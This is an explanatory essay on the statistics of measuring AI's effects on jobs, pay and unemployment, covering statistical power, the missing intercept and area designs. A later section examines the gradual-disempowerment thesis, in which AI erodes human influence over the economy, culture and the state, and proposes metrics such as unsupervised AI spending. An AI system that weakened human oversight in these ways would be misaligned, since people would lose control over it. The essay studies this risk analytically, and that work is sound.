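- The standard error is 3.3 / 1.96 = 1.68 points.
- The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 1.68 = 4.7 points.

The ADP payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The survey would almost certainly have detected a national gap of that size, so its null result is good evidence against one (leaving aside the problems with the survey's weights, which the formula ignores). But if the true gap were 2.2 points, the survey would produce a significant result only about one time in four, so its null result is poor evidence against a small gap.

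The next table applies the formula to some of the other estimates.

| Estimate | Value | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll gap, firms present since 2018 | −17.9 points | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| The same, controlling for college share | −9.1 points | 5.3 | 14.8 |
| Payroll gap, firms present since 2021, controlling for college share | −5.9 points | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Job advertisements per 10 points of predicted AI use (Hartley and colleagues) | −2.7% | 2.7 | 7.6 |

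Controlling for college share shrinks the payroll gap but also makes the estimate much less precise, because exposed occupations are mostly the ones that employ graduates. Among firms present since 2021, the gap without the control was 19.3 points. Even if AI had caused all of it, a regression with a standard error of 7.5 points would have failed to find a significant effect about one time in four. The loss of significance is therefore weaker evidence against an AI effect than the drop in the estimate.

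A study's minimum detectable effect is useful when compared with a benchmark chosen beforehand. Comparing it with the study's own estimate adds nothing, because any estimate that isn't significant is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares its own regression of countries' employment growth on an index of AI hiring with such a benchmark. At best, the regression could detect a difference of 0.70 percentage points in annual growth per standard deviation of the index. That is larger than any employment effect that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation, so the regression would probably have missed an effect as large as theirs.

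One study can also contain both informative and uninformative null results. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether changes such as different prompts helped markets of AI agents reach accurate prices. In the hardest setting, the typical error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable change was 0.36, so the researchers could have detected a drop of about half. In an easier setting, the error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable change was 0.38, so even a treatment that eliminated the error would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of producing a significant result.

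Once a study is finished, its confidence interval is a better guide to what it rules out than its minimum detectable effect. The Danish estimates for chatbot users' earnings exclude average effects larger than 2%, which implies a standard error of about 1% and a minimum detectable effect of about 2.9%. The study had only an even chance of detecting a true effect of 2%. But because the estimates were close to zero, effects much larger than 2% are hard to reconcile with the data.

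### When few firms adopt

An average over all firms includes those that never used AI. If adopters and other firms are of similar size,

average effect = share of firms that adopt × effect on adopters

If 20% of firms adopt AI and each cuts employment by 3%, average employment falls by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6%. A study that rules out only average effects larger than 2% can't exclude this. Adopters could have cut up to 2 / 0.2 = 10% of their staff, and the study's result would still hold.

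The largest cut at adopters that the finding leaves possible depends on who counts as an adopter. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 24% of American employers were using AI by October 2026. With that share, an average cut of at most 2% could still mean cuts of up to 8.3% at adopters. With the Atlanta Fed's share of 78%, the maximum is only 2.6%.

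Larger samples help less than one might hope, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting an effect diluted to a fifth of its size takes 25 times as many firms. Researchers can avoid dilution by comparing adopters directly with other firms, but a small number of adopters then causes a different problem. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, a lecture handout, gives the formula for a randomised trial:

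minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1 / (P × (1 − P))) × √(σ² / N)

P is the share of the sample that receives the treatment, σ² the variance of the outcome and N the sample size. The first square root is 2 when half the firms adopt and 5.3 when 3.7% do, which is the share of firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample that recruited staff to integrate AI. With the same number of firms, the smallest detectable effect is more than two and a half times as large at the lower adoption rate. The formula does not account for bias from selection into adoption.

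### Groups hidden in a total

A large job loss in a small group can also be hard to detect in total employment. In the ADP records, the jobs missing among young workers in exposed occupations amount to at most about 1.2% of total employment. To detect a fall of that size reliably, a study would need a standard error of about 0.4%. All the comparisons in the table above have much larger standard errors.

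*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) shows the same pattern in American household survey data. It found almost no change in full-time employment in exposed occupations (−0.9 log points, standard error 1.4). For the same difference in exposure, employment of people under 30 fell by 8.2 log points (standard error 1.9) and part-time employment fell by 7.3 (standard error 2.5), so the full-time figure alone would have missed both declines. The decline among people under 30 barely changed when Dominski and Lee excluded computing and mathematical occupations.

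The choice of outcome can also hide an effect. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but found suggestive evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of young people into exposed occupations. Slower hiring need not raise unemployment, because people who fail to get one kind of job may take another or stay in education.

A researcher who tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result even if no effect exists. The result for young workers is more credible than most subgroup findings because several datasets show it, but researchers chose the other datasets after the first had drawn attention to that age group. Researchers can reduce the risk of false positives by naming the subgroups before they look at the data.

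### Why household surveys can't follow small groups

The Current Population Survey reaches about 60,000 American households a month, enough to estimate the national unemployment rate. But it doesn't oversample particular ages or occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 30 and 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, and between 17 and 41 home health aides.

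As a rough rule, the standard error of a group's estimated size is about 1/√n of that size, where n is the number of respondents in the group. For 36 young software developers, about the middle of the survey's monthly range, that is 1/6, or 17%. The change between November 2022 and June 2026 involves two such counts from different households, so its standard error is √2 × 17%, or 24%. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 24%, or about 66%. With 17 health aides in each month, it would be 96%, so the survey would reliably detect a decline only if almost the entire occupation disappeared.

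To detect a fall of 19%, the survey would need about 430 young developers at each date, roughly twelve times as many as it has. Combining several months helps less than it seems, because the survey returns to the same households and counts many of the same people again. Grouping occupations into fifths by exposure helps more, but the result then describes a mix of jobs.

### Why effects may arrive late

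Even a precise estimate covers only the period of its data, and new technologies often need other investment before they change much. In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the resulting pattern a **productivity J-curve**. Firms that adopt a new technology spend time training people, preparing data and redesigning procedures. National accounts mostly don't count this work as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, when the investment pays off.

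For example, a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. After buying an AI system, it assigns ten people to prepare its records and rewrite its procedures, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity has dropped by 10%, while the payroll hasn't changed. Once the preparation is finished, the firm might expand, or it might find that it needs only 90 people. A study that ends before then would find no effect on employment in either case.

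Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark fits this early stage, since most employers they surveyed in 11 exposed occupations have taken initiatives on chatbots, such as encouraging their use or offering training, while pay and hours have stayed the same. That is plausible, but the same facts would appear if chatbots had little effect on the demand for labour. The J-curve can explain almost any early null result, so it becomes testable only when someone says how long the dip should last. Past technologies give a rough idea. Esposito and Zhang note that 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, 45% used generative AI for their jobs. Faster take-up may shorten the delay, although firms take longer to redesign their work than their staff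 take to start using a chatbot.

Sticky wages can delay an effect on pay. Employers seldom cut salaries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that the same is true of pay for new hires. A firm that freezes pay while prices rise by 3% a year needs more than three years to lower real wages by 10%. Pay may also be stable for reasons unrelated to delay. Autor and Thompson, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite, argue that the direction of the change depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Pay may rise if AI takes over the simple parts of a job, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and may fall if AI takes over the expert parts. These opposing effects could average out to zero, and data covering a longer period would not necessarily reveal them.

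**Attrition** delays job losses. A firm that needs 12% fewer people and loses 1% of its staff each month can shrink that much in about a year by hiring nobody. It takes two years if the firm replaces half of those who leave, and longer if workers leave less often, as American workers have since 2022. Some firms lay people off instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and others, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

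### New work that payrolls record late

Jobs that AI creates may take even longer to appear in the data. Esposito and Zhang argue that official statistics record job losses at established firms promptly but new work late. Both work at micro1, which supplies AI developers with human experts, so they have a commercial connection to the idea that AI creates new work. But their data mostly come from public sources, so others can check the calculations more easily.

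One analysis of Census Bureau records covers the spread of computers, dividing American firms into those that already had employees before 1978 and those that first hired in 1978 or later. By 1998 the newer firms had 45.7 million employees, or 42% of all payroll jobs. Employment at the older firms had fallen by 5.7 million, while total employment had risen by 37.4 million. A sample of only the older firms would therefore have shown employment falling by 8% during a period of strong growth. The main ADP sample has a similar gap in its coverage of new firms.

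The 42% shows how much a study can miss when it follows a fixed set of employers. It doesn't show that computers created those jobs. New firms replace old ones in any economy, and Esposito and Zhang accept that this accounting can't identify the effect of a technology.

For the AI period, they used Bureau of Labor Statistics records of jobs gained and lost at workplaces in 72 industries. They added up the changes from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026 and compared industries in the same sector that differ in AI exposure, measured as the average beta score of an industry's occupations. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's 2019 employment.

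| Outcome | Difference | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs gained at new workplaces | +0.24 | 1.91 | 5.3 |
| Net change at existing workplaces, including closures | −1.09 | 1.85 | 5.2 |
| Total | −0.85 | 0.98 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is significant, so Esposito and Zhang report no gradient on AI exposure. But the interval for the total runs from about −2.8% to +1.1%, so the result does not rule out a 2.8% loss of employment, which would matter a great deal to those industries. Averaging over whole industries also hides differences between occupations and age groups.

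Esposito and Zhang compare this result with a model in which AI lowers the cost of existing work and of starting new products. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately, which they say the data exclude. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23%, reaching their lowest point in the fourth year. A study would need a standard error of about 0.08% to detect a drop that small. They conclude that the payroll data fit both their model and no effect at all, which means the data don't confirm the model.

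Their model would gain more support from evidence that separates the two cases. They expect AI's effects to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers. The ADP records fit that pattern, but remote work or a weak job market for graduates could also produce it. As evidence of new work, they cite two studies in which 10 to 20% more firms started after ChatGPT's release in the industries where AI helps most with founding a business. Those studies count registrations, applications and venture-backed start-ups, many of which may never employ anyone. The number of American businesses without employees also rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs. But most such businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't link the rise to AI.

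### How delay can bias the record in either direction

Early data can make AI's effect on jobs look better or worse than it will eventually be, depending on whether the new jobs or the losses come first. If AI eventually eliminates 100 jobs and creates 80, for example, early data could show a net loss larger than the eventual 20 if the losses come first, or a net gain if the new jobs do.

| After two years | Jobs lost so far | Jobs created so far | Net change in the data |
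|---|---|---|---|
| Firms cut quickly and new firms hire slowly | 90 | 20 | −70 |
| Firms wait for staff to leave and new firms hire quickly | 20 | 60 | +40 |

In the first case, the loss would appear three and a half times its eventual size, and in the second, AI would appear to create jobs. If firms initially stop hiring because they expect more from AI than it delivers, the early data could show a job loss that later disappears.

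In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, a true fall of 0.23% in hours looks like a fall of 0.6 to 1.0% when new work takes an average of one to three years to enter the statistics. The apparent recovery comes up to five years late. They assume that statistics record every loss immediately, so the delay in their simulation can only exaggerate the damage. But payrolls also miss some losses. A freelance translator whose clients switch to a chatbot loses income without leaving any payroll, and the evidence of replacement is clearest on freelance platforms. Whether payroll data overstate or understate the harm depends on how much new work and how much lost work goes unrecorded.

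Longer data would capture delayed effects, but the estimates would be less precise because the effects of other causes also accumulate. In the computer era, Esposito and Zhang found that by 1982 one standard deviation more exposure to automation was associated with job losses at older firms equal to 5.0% of the industry's 1978 employment, with a standard error of 1.8. By 1998 the estimated loss was 9.4%, but the standard error was 6.6. The minimum detectable effect rose from about 5 points to about 18, so the 1998 loss, unlike the 1982 loss, was not distinguishable from zero.

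## Moving from gaps between groups to effects on the whole economy

A difference-in-differences measures how far exposed jobs or firms have moved away from others. More data would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the economy as a whole has fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. Stevens found that firms replaced freelancers with AI, but notes that total demand for labour could still be rising.

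### The missing intercept

Two invented cases each start with 100 exposed jobs and 100 comparison jobs. In the first, five people lose exposed jobs and find comparison jobs. In the second, AI replaces some exposed workers, who then spend less, so employers in both groups need fewer people.

| | Exposed jobs | Comparison jobs | Estimate | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers move | 95 | 105 | −5 − 5 = −10 | 0 |
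| Demand falls everywhere | 90 | 95 | −10 − (−5) = −5 | −15 jobs, or −7.5% |

The larger estimate belongs to the case with no overall loss. A regression on the change in jobs shows why:

change in jobs = λ + β × Exposed

In the first case λ is +5 and β is −10, and in the second both are −5. Because λ applies to both groups, the total changes by 2λ + β, but researchers report only β. In these examples AI is the only cause of λ, but in real data the regression can't separate AI's part from the effects of recessions and other common causes. Economists call AI's part of λ the **missing intercept**. *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, explains that the fixed effects absorb the economy-wide effects.

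For a person or firm that gains access to a tool, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters, breaks the estimate down in a similar way:

estimate = effect of own access + (market-wide effect on users − market-wide effect on non-users)

If the tool changes the market equally for both groups, the bracketed term is zero and the estimate correctly measures the effect of access on one user. But applicants as a group may still gain nothing if employers stop trusting polished letters because everyone can produce them.

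The same problem affects the estimate that missing jobs among young American workers amount to at most about 1.2% of total employment. It assumes that AI did not change employment in the comparison occupations or among older workers. The true loss is larger if AI also reduced employment in either group, and smaller if displaced young people found work in the comparison occupations.

### How AI reaches the comparison group

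Workers moving between occupations make the estimated loss too large, as in the first case above. They may also push down pay in the jobs they move to.

AI can appear to create jobs when adopters take sales from competitors. If an adopter grows from 100 to 105 employees by taking customers from a rival, which shrinks from 100 to 95, comparing the two gives an estimated effect of +10 jobs, even though total employment hasn't changed. This may explain part of the 10.2% employment gain among Ramp's heavy AI spenders, although nobody has tested it.

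**Lower prices** have the opposite effect. If an accountancy firm uses AI to cut its fees, its clients can spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs in both groups that the estimate misses.

**Lost spending** is the channel with the most alarming theory behind it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a spiral in which each firm saves money by replacing staff, but the lost wages reduce other firms' sales, which pushes those firms to automate as well. The model assumes that workers spend 70 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 30, so moving a dollar from wages to profits cuts consumption by 40 cents. The effect could be large because the top fifth of American earners, many of them in exposed office jobs, account for an estimated 47 to 65% of consumer spending. Whether the spiral stops by itself depends on how fast firms adopt AI and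 how fast new kinds of work appear. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. Comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones can miss some of this harm, because when an accountant loses her job and stops eating out, a cook in the comparison group may lose shifts.

New firms may hire from both groups, or create jobs that belong to neither. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Such work appears late in payroll data, and an exposure score based on today's occupations can't include it.

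### Comparing whole areas

Researchers can capture more of the total effect by comparing larger units, such as towns instead of occupations. If a displaced clerk finds work in a local shop, a comparison of towns no longer counts that as a loss. It also picks up local knock-on effects, such as a restaurant closing because the clerks who ate there have gone. But it still misses effects that spread between towns, such as cheaper goods, lost customers elsewhere and changes in national interest rates.

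Towns rarely record their own AI use, so researchers estimate it with an exposure-share method, also called a shift-share or Bartik design:

exposure of an area = Σₖ (industry k's share of local jobs in a base year × industry k's national AI use)

Suppose AI use is 50% in office services and 5% in farming. A town with 40% of its jobs in office services and 60% in farming has an exposure of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23. A town with a 10/90 split has an exposure of 9.5. The researcher then tests whether employment changed more in the first town. Using old job shares keeps a firm's recent hiring from affecting its town's exposure.

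The method requires either that towns with different mixes of industries would have changed alike without AI, or that AI spread across many industries in a way unrelated to anything else that happened to them. Both assumptions are doubtful because software and finance, which use AI most, also went through the pandemic boom and the rise in interest rates.

The best-known estimates of this kind concern industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work in an American local labour market by about 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas. They then used a model of trade between areas, in which customers elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods, and estimated a national effect of about 0.2 points. The regional comparison alone could not check this adjustment, which roughly halved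 the estimate. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new jobs in services made up for the losses. Even a convincing local estimate therefore doesn't establish the national effect, which may also differ between countries.

*The Missing Intercept Problem*, a set of slides on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, gives a similar example from trade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. They got this figure by multiplying a regional coefficient by total Chinese import penetration. This is valid only under strong assumptions, roughly that imports had no effect common to all regions.

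Estimates of AI's local effects on employment differ in sign. Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) measured AI adoption by the share of workers in AI-related occupations and found that it reduced employment in American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020, after accounting for robots and other information technology. A study by Johnston and Makridis compares the same industry in different states, where its mix of jobs can differ. The oil and gas industry in Texas, for example, employs more programmers and marketers than the one in Oklahoma. ProMarket reports that by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised output by about 10% and employment by 3.9%. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, which appears to describe the same study, gives about 7% for output and 4% for employment.

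The two studies cover different periods and different kinds of AI, so both could be right. But the study by state and industry removes the effects of all statewide changes in a given year, including any fall in local spending. It is therefore closer to a comparison of firms than of areas, and some of the extra jobs in Texas may be jobs that Oklahoma lost.

### A study of Beijing neighbourhoods

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, applied an area design to 1,383 neighbourhoods from 2020 to 2024. They had five language models rate occupations' exposure to AI, and used nearly 5 million job advertisements to calculate each neighbourhood's exposure in 2018. They measured the effect on average advertised wages, not on the number of jobs. After 2022, wages fell by about 13% (a coefficient of −0.140) for each standard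 deviation of exposure. The coefficient was −0.193 in 2023 and −0.103 in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

He and colleagues controlled for three other shocks: the crackdown on technology firms, the recovery from the pandemic, and the property slump. The estimate rose slightly, to −0.151, and they take this as a sign that these shocks did not cause it. The controls are too crude to support this. The control for the technology crackdown is the software industry's share of a neighbourhood's advertisements in 2018, so a neighbourhood full of small software firms would score the same as one with a large platform company under investigation. All three controls also allow for a change only from 2023 onwards, although the crackdown began in 2021. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked that same year, before ChatGPT was released.

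The pre-trend test cannot reliably detect a difference as large as the estimated effect of AI. The coefficients for 2020 and 2021 are +0.065 and +0.023 relative to 2022, and neither is significant. But the reported p-value for 2020 implies a standard error of about 0.09, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.25. If the drift from 2020 to 2022 had continued at the same rate, it would explain about a sixth of the gap in 2023 and nearly two thirds of the gap in 2024.

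He and colleagues also shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, and only two of the shuffles gave a more extreme estimate. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other causes that affected the same places. Exposed neighbourhoods are also clustered, and shuffling breaks up those clusters, so the test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Their shift-share estimate, −0.436, is about three times the main estimate and fails its pre-trend test (p = 0.004).

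Neighbourhoods are also too small to show the effect on a city, because people commute across Beijing and a programmer who can't find work in one district can apply in the next. The study is evidence that advertised pay fell in exposed districts relative to others, for reasons that may include AI, but it doesn't show what happened to pay in Beijing as a whole.

### What national figures show

National statistics include every channel through which AI affects the economy, but they have no comparison group. According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the pandemic raised unemployment so sharply that the effect was clear without elaborate methods, but AI's effects may be more like those of the internet or trade with China, which trade policy and the business cycle can obscure.

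*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026), gives the most detailed national account so far. It uses the Current Population Survey to divide the American labour force by how much of each worker's occupation is exposed to AI.

| Share of tasks exposed | Share of labour force | Rise in unemployment rate, end of 2022 to May 2026 |
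|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 34% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | 43% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | 19% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | 4% | 1.4 points |

The total unemployment rate rose by 0.7 points. If the two more exposed groups had seen the same 0.4-point rise as the others, the total would have been lower by only 0.19 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 1.0, or about 0.08 points. The gap between groups accounts for roughly a ninth of the increase. The 0.4-point rise common to all groups may or may not include an effect of AI on everyone's job prospects. Such an effect would be the missing intercept.

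About 0.2 points of the total come from people without an exposure score. Most are new entrants to the labour force with no previous occupation, the group AI is expected to affect first. When Ahn and Carollo assigned them scores based on similar workers, the rise in the least exposed group increased from 0.4 to 0.9 points, which narrowed the gap considerably.

Most of the extra unemployment among exposed workers came from slower hiring. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

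u = s / (s + f)

For workers with high exposure in industries that use AI heavily, s has averaged 0.7% since 2012 and f 22.9%, which gives 3.0%. If f fell to 18.9%, unemployment would rise to 3.6% without a single extra layoff. (Errors in the survey make the formula understate actual unemployment a little.)

Ahn and Carollo estimated the trends in s and f to remove the effects of the business cycle. They calculated that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain once temporary swings had passed, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022. Workers in more exposed occupations, about half of the labour force under this broader definition, account for 0.17 points of the rise. The estimate is very uncertain. The model also assumes a business cycle lasts three years, so a longer hiring slump could show up as a permanent change.

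A separate calculation, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work have become, puts AI's contribution at 0.09 to 0.14 points. It treats everything predicted by exposure and AI-related job advertisements as an effect of AI, so it doesn't test for other causes. Ahn and Carollo mention economic uncertainty as a possible reason for weak hiring, and hiring of exposed workers recovered somewhat in early 2026.

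Their evidence makes a national effect of a few tenths of a point plausible and a large rise in unemployment confined to exposed workers less likely. Neither this evidence nor the growth in total payroll employment can rule out an effect that reached all groups.

### When no comparison group is left

All these comparisons need a group of people whom AI has barely affected, and that group is shrinking. Suppose AI cuts a group's employment by 1% for every 10% of the group's tasks it takes over, and the two groups being compared are the same size.

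| Stage | Tasks taken over: exposed | Tasks taken over: comparison | Estimate | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 0% | −4 points | −2% |
| Middle | 80% | 40% | −4 points | −6% |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 0 | −10% |

Between the early and middle stages, the total loss triples while the estimate stays the same. At the late stage, when the loss is largest, the estimate is zero. A researcher who followed only the gap would conclude that the effect had levelled off and then disappeared.

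Even now, few occupations are untouched by AI. In Ahn and Carollo's least exposed group, cashiers have an exposure score of 0.24, and of the ten largest occupations only janitors and housekeepers score zero. Another 6% of the labour force work in low-exposure jobs in industries that use AI heavily, such as power-line installers at electricity companies. If their employers cut staff because of AI, they too are a poor comparison group.

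Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, since most job moves and lost spending stay within a country. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* made this comparison and found employment growth 0.3 to 0.6 points lower for each additional standard deviation of AI hiring. The estimate became statistically insignificant when each country was allowed its own trend, and the p-value of the main estimate was 0.041 or 0.061 depending on how the standard errors were computed. Comparing countries also misses any effect AI has on all of them at once.

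Other methods try to recover the intercept itself. Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, shows that under certain conditions a change in private spending affects the whole economy exactly as a change in government spending does, so estimates of the effects of government spending can supply the intercept. This could help with the lost-spending channel, but AI also changes what firms can produce and at what price. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* estimates the common and individual effects together, with examples from government spending and stock-market wealth. Both of these have risen and fallen many times, which gives researchers many episodes to study, whereas AI use has mostly risen, in a single episode.

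This limitation matters most for a change that affects a whole society. If AI weakened the bargaining position of nearly all employees at about the same time, pay in exposed and unexposed jobs would fall together, and a difference-in-differences estimate would show no effect.

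## Turning human disempowerment into measurable outcomes

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict a loss of influence for nearly everyone. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner wants and none tries to seize power.

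### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most people have money to spend because employers need their labour. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI replaces workers, that income goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms, through shares or state payments, while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

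Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, which limited the harm that ideas and customs could do. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulates.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies and relied on automated surveillance would need its citizens less. It could still hold elections but respond less to voters.

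Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems could just as easily make each other worse as keep each other in check. Companies can spend AI profits on lobbying against limits on AI, as tobacco firms once used their money to influence policy and public attitudes. Trying to fix a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government while it stops needing them.

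Kulveit and colleagues support all this with theory and historical examples but don't estimate any of it. Part of the claim also can't be tested with present-day data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. Researchers could measure influence today, but they can't observe whether a loss will be permanent.

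### Four effects to estimate

The route through jobs and taxes consists of four separate effects, and each needs its own outcome and its own comparison.

| Effect | Outcome to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI on labour demand | Employment, hiring and pay | Many studies, with a disputed gap for young Americans and almost no change in Danish pay |
| Labour demand on labour's share of income | Wages and benefits as a share of national income | Kulveit and colleagues argue from theory and give no estimate |
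| Labour's share on tax bases and bargaining power | Share of tax revenue that comes from work; results of wage negotiations | The same |
| Tax bases and bargaining power on how far governments and firms respond to people | How closely decisions follow what people want | For governments, studies of oil-rich states, which disagree |

The second effect doesn't require any job losses. Suppose a company has an income of $100 and pays its staff $60. If AI raises its income to $110 and the wage bill stays the same, labour's share falls from 60% to 54.5%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. We can therefore learn little about labour's share from a study that finds no effect on employment. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the American share has stayed near 60% for over a century. But some official measures have drifted down since about 2000, so researchers would have to separate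 any effect of AI from this earlier decline.

The third effect depends on tax policy. For example, a government might tax labour income at 30% and capital income at 15% in an economy with an income of 100.

| | Labour's share 60% | Labour's share 50% | Labour's share 50%, capital taxed at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 22.5 | 24 |
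| Part that comes from labour | 75% | 67% | 62.5% |

Raising the tax on capital restores the government's revenue but makes the government less dependent on workers. *Position* (2026) overlooks this problem. It warns that governments that rely on AI revenue will lose interest in their citizens, and urges them to pass a "token tax" on AI before that happens. The tax may still be worth having, since people need the money, but by the paper's own reasoning it would bring in the kind of revenue the paper warns about.

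Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If each of the four effects had an independent 70% chance of being real, the chance that all four were real would be only 0.7⁴, or 24%. But the hypothesis doesn't depend on this route alone. A government that automates its police could ignore protests even if everybody still had a job, so evidence against one effect would weaken the hypothesis without refuting it.

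### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, but admit that many systems have no outside reference point. The table lists five of their metrics, along with what a researcher would need to know before using them.

| Metric | Who could collect it | What else would change it | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Statistical offices, with a question in their business surveys | How firms define a major decision; older automated systems | Similar firms that delegate later |
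| Spending by AI systems without human supervision | Banks and payment companies, if they label such purchases | Growth of online payments; automatic renewals; prices | Customers who get access to AI agents later |
| AI's share of GDP | National statistical offices | Prices of chips and electricity; accounting rules | Other countries, which are adopting AI too |
| Complexity of legislation | Researchers, from published laws | New subjects to regulate; coalition deals; drafting habits | Legislatures whose drafters don't use AI |
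| Share of widely read or watched content made mainly by AI | Online platforms | Errors in detecting AI content; changes to recommendations | Languages or countries where the tools arrive later |

Corporate decisions are the hardest to count. A retailer's software may set a million prices a day while its directors make one decision to close 40 shops. If the survey counts every decision equally, AI appears to make almost all of the company's decisions. If it counts only "major" ones, each firm has to judge what is major, and the answers may change with the question's wording, as happened with the Census Bureau's question on AI use. Executives may also hesitate to admit that they follow AI advice.

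Payment data would be more reliable, because each purchase has a date and an amount. They would also allow a natural experiment. If a payment company raised the amount that AI agents may spend without approval for randomly chosen customers, researchers could measure how much more spending people handed over to the agents. They would still need to find out whether customers wanted the purchases.

The complexity of legislation is meant to measure how well people can understand the law. AI could lengthen laws by making them easier to draft, but it could also help citizens understand them by explaining them in plain language. The metric would then worsen even though people understood the law better.

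All five metrics measure how much people delegate, not how much influence they have. An owner who lets software choose suppliers but can reverse any choice has given up little influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes counting how often officials challenge AI recommendations and treating a falling rate as a sign that they are losing the ability to do so. The rate would also fall if the recommendations got better. To separate these explanations, an auditor could insert deliberately bad recommendations at random and record how many the officials catch.

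*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might never notice a loss of cultural influence, because culture forms the preferences by which they would judge it. Satisfaction surveys would then miss the loss. The paper doesn't test this claim, which is hard to refute because it treats contentment as consistent with disempowerment. Researchers could make it testable by recording people's values now and later comparing how they have changed among groups that get more or less of their news and entertainment from AI.

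### What oil states suggest about the last link

Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Oil revenue resembles future AI revenue in that a government can collect it without most people's work. Evidence that rentier states answer less to their citizens would support the last of the four effects.

Many studies found that oil-rich dictatorships were less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, objected that such studies compared countries that may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways. They assembled data going back to 1800 and used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. They measured democracy with the Polity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They found no sign that oil reduces democracy, and some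 estimates were slightly positive.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with the result for the period up to the 1970s. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few international companies kept most of the profit. Governments then renegotiated contracts and nationalised the industry. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Only then could oil money free a government from depending on its taxpayers. The table gives the chance, in percent per year, that a country became a democracy.

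| Group | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil producers | 1.74 | 1.56 | −0.18 |
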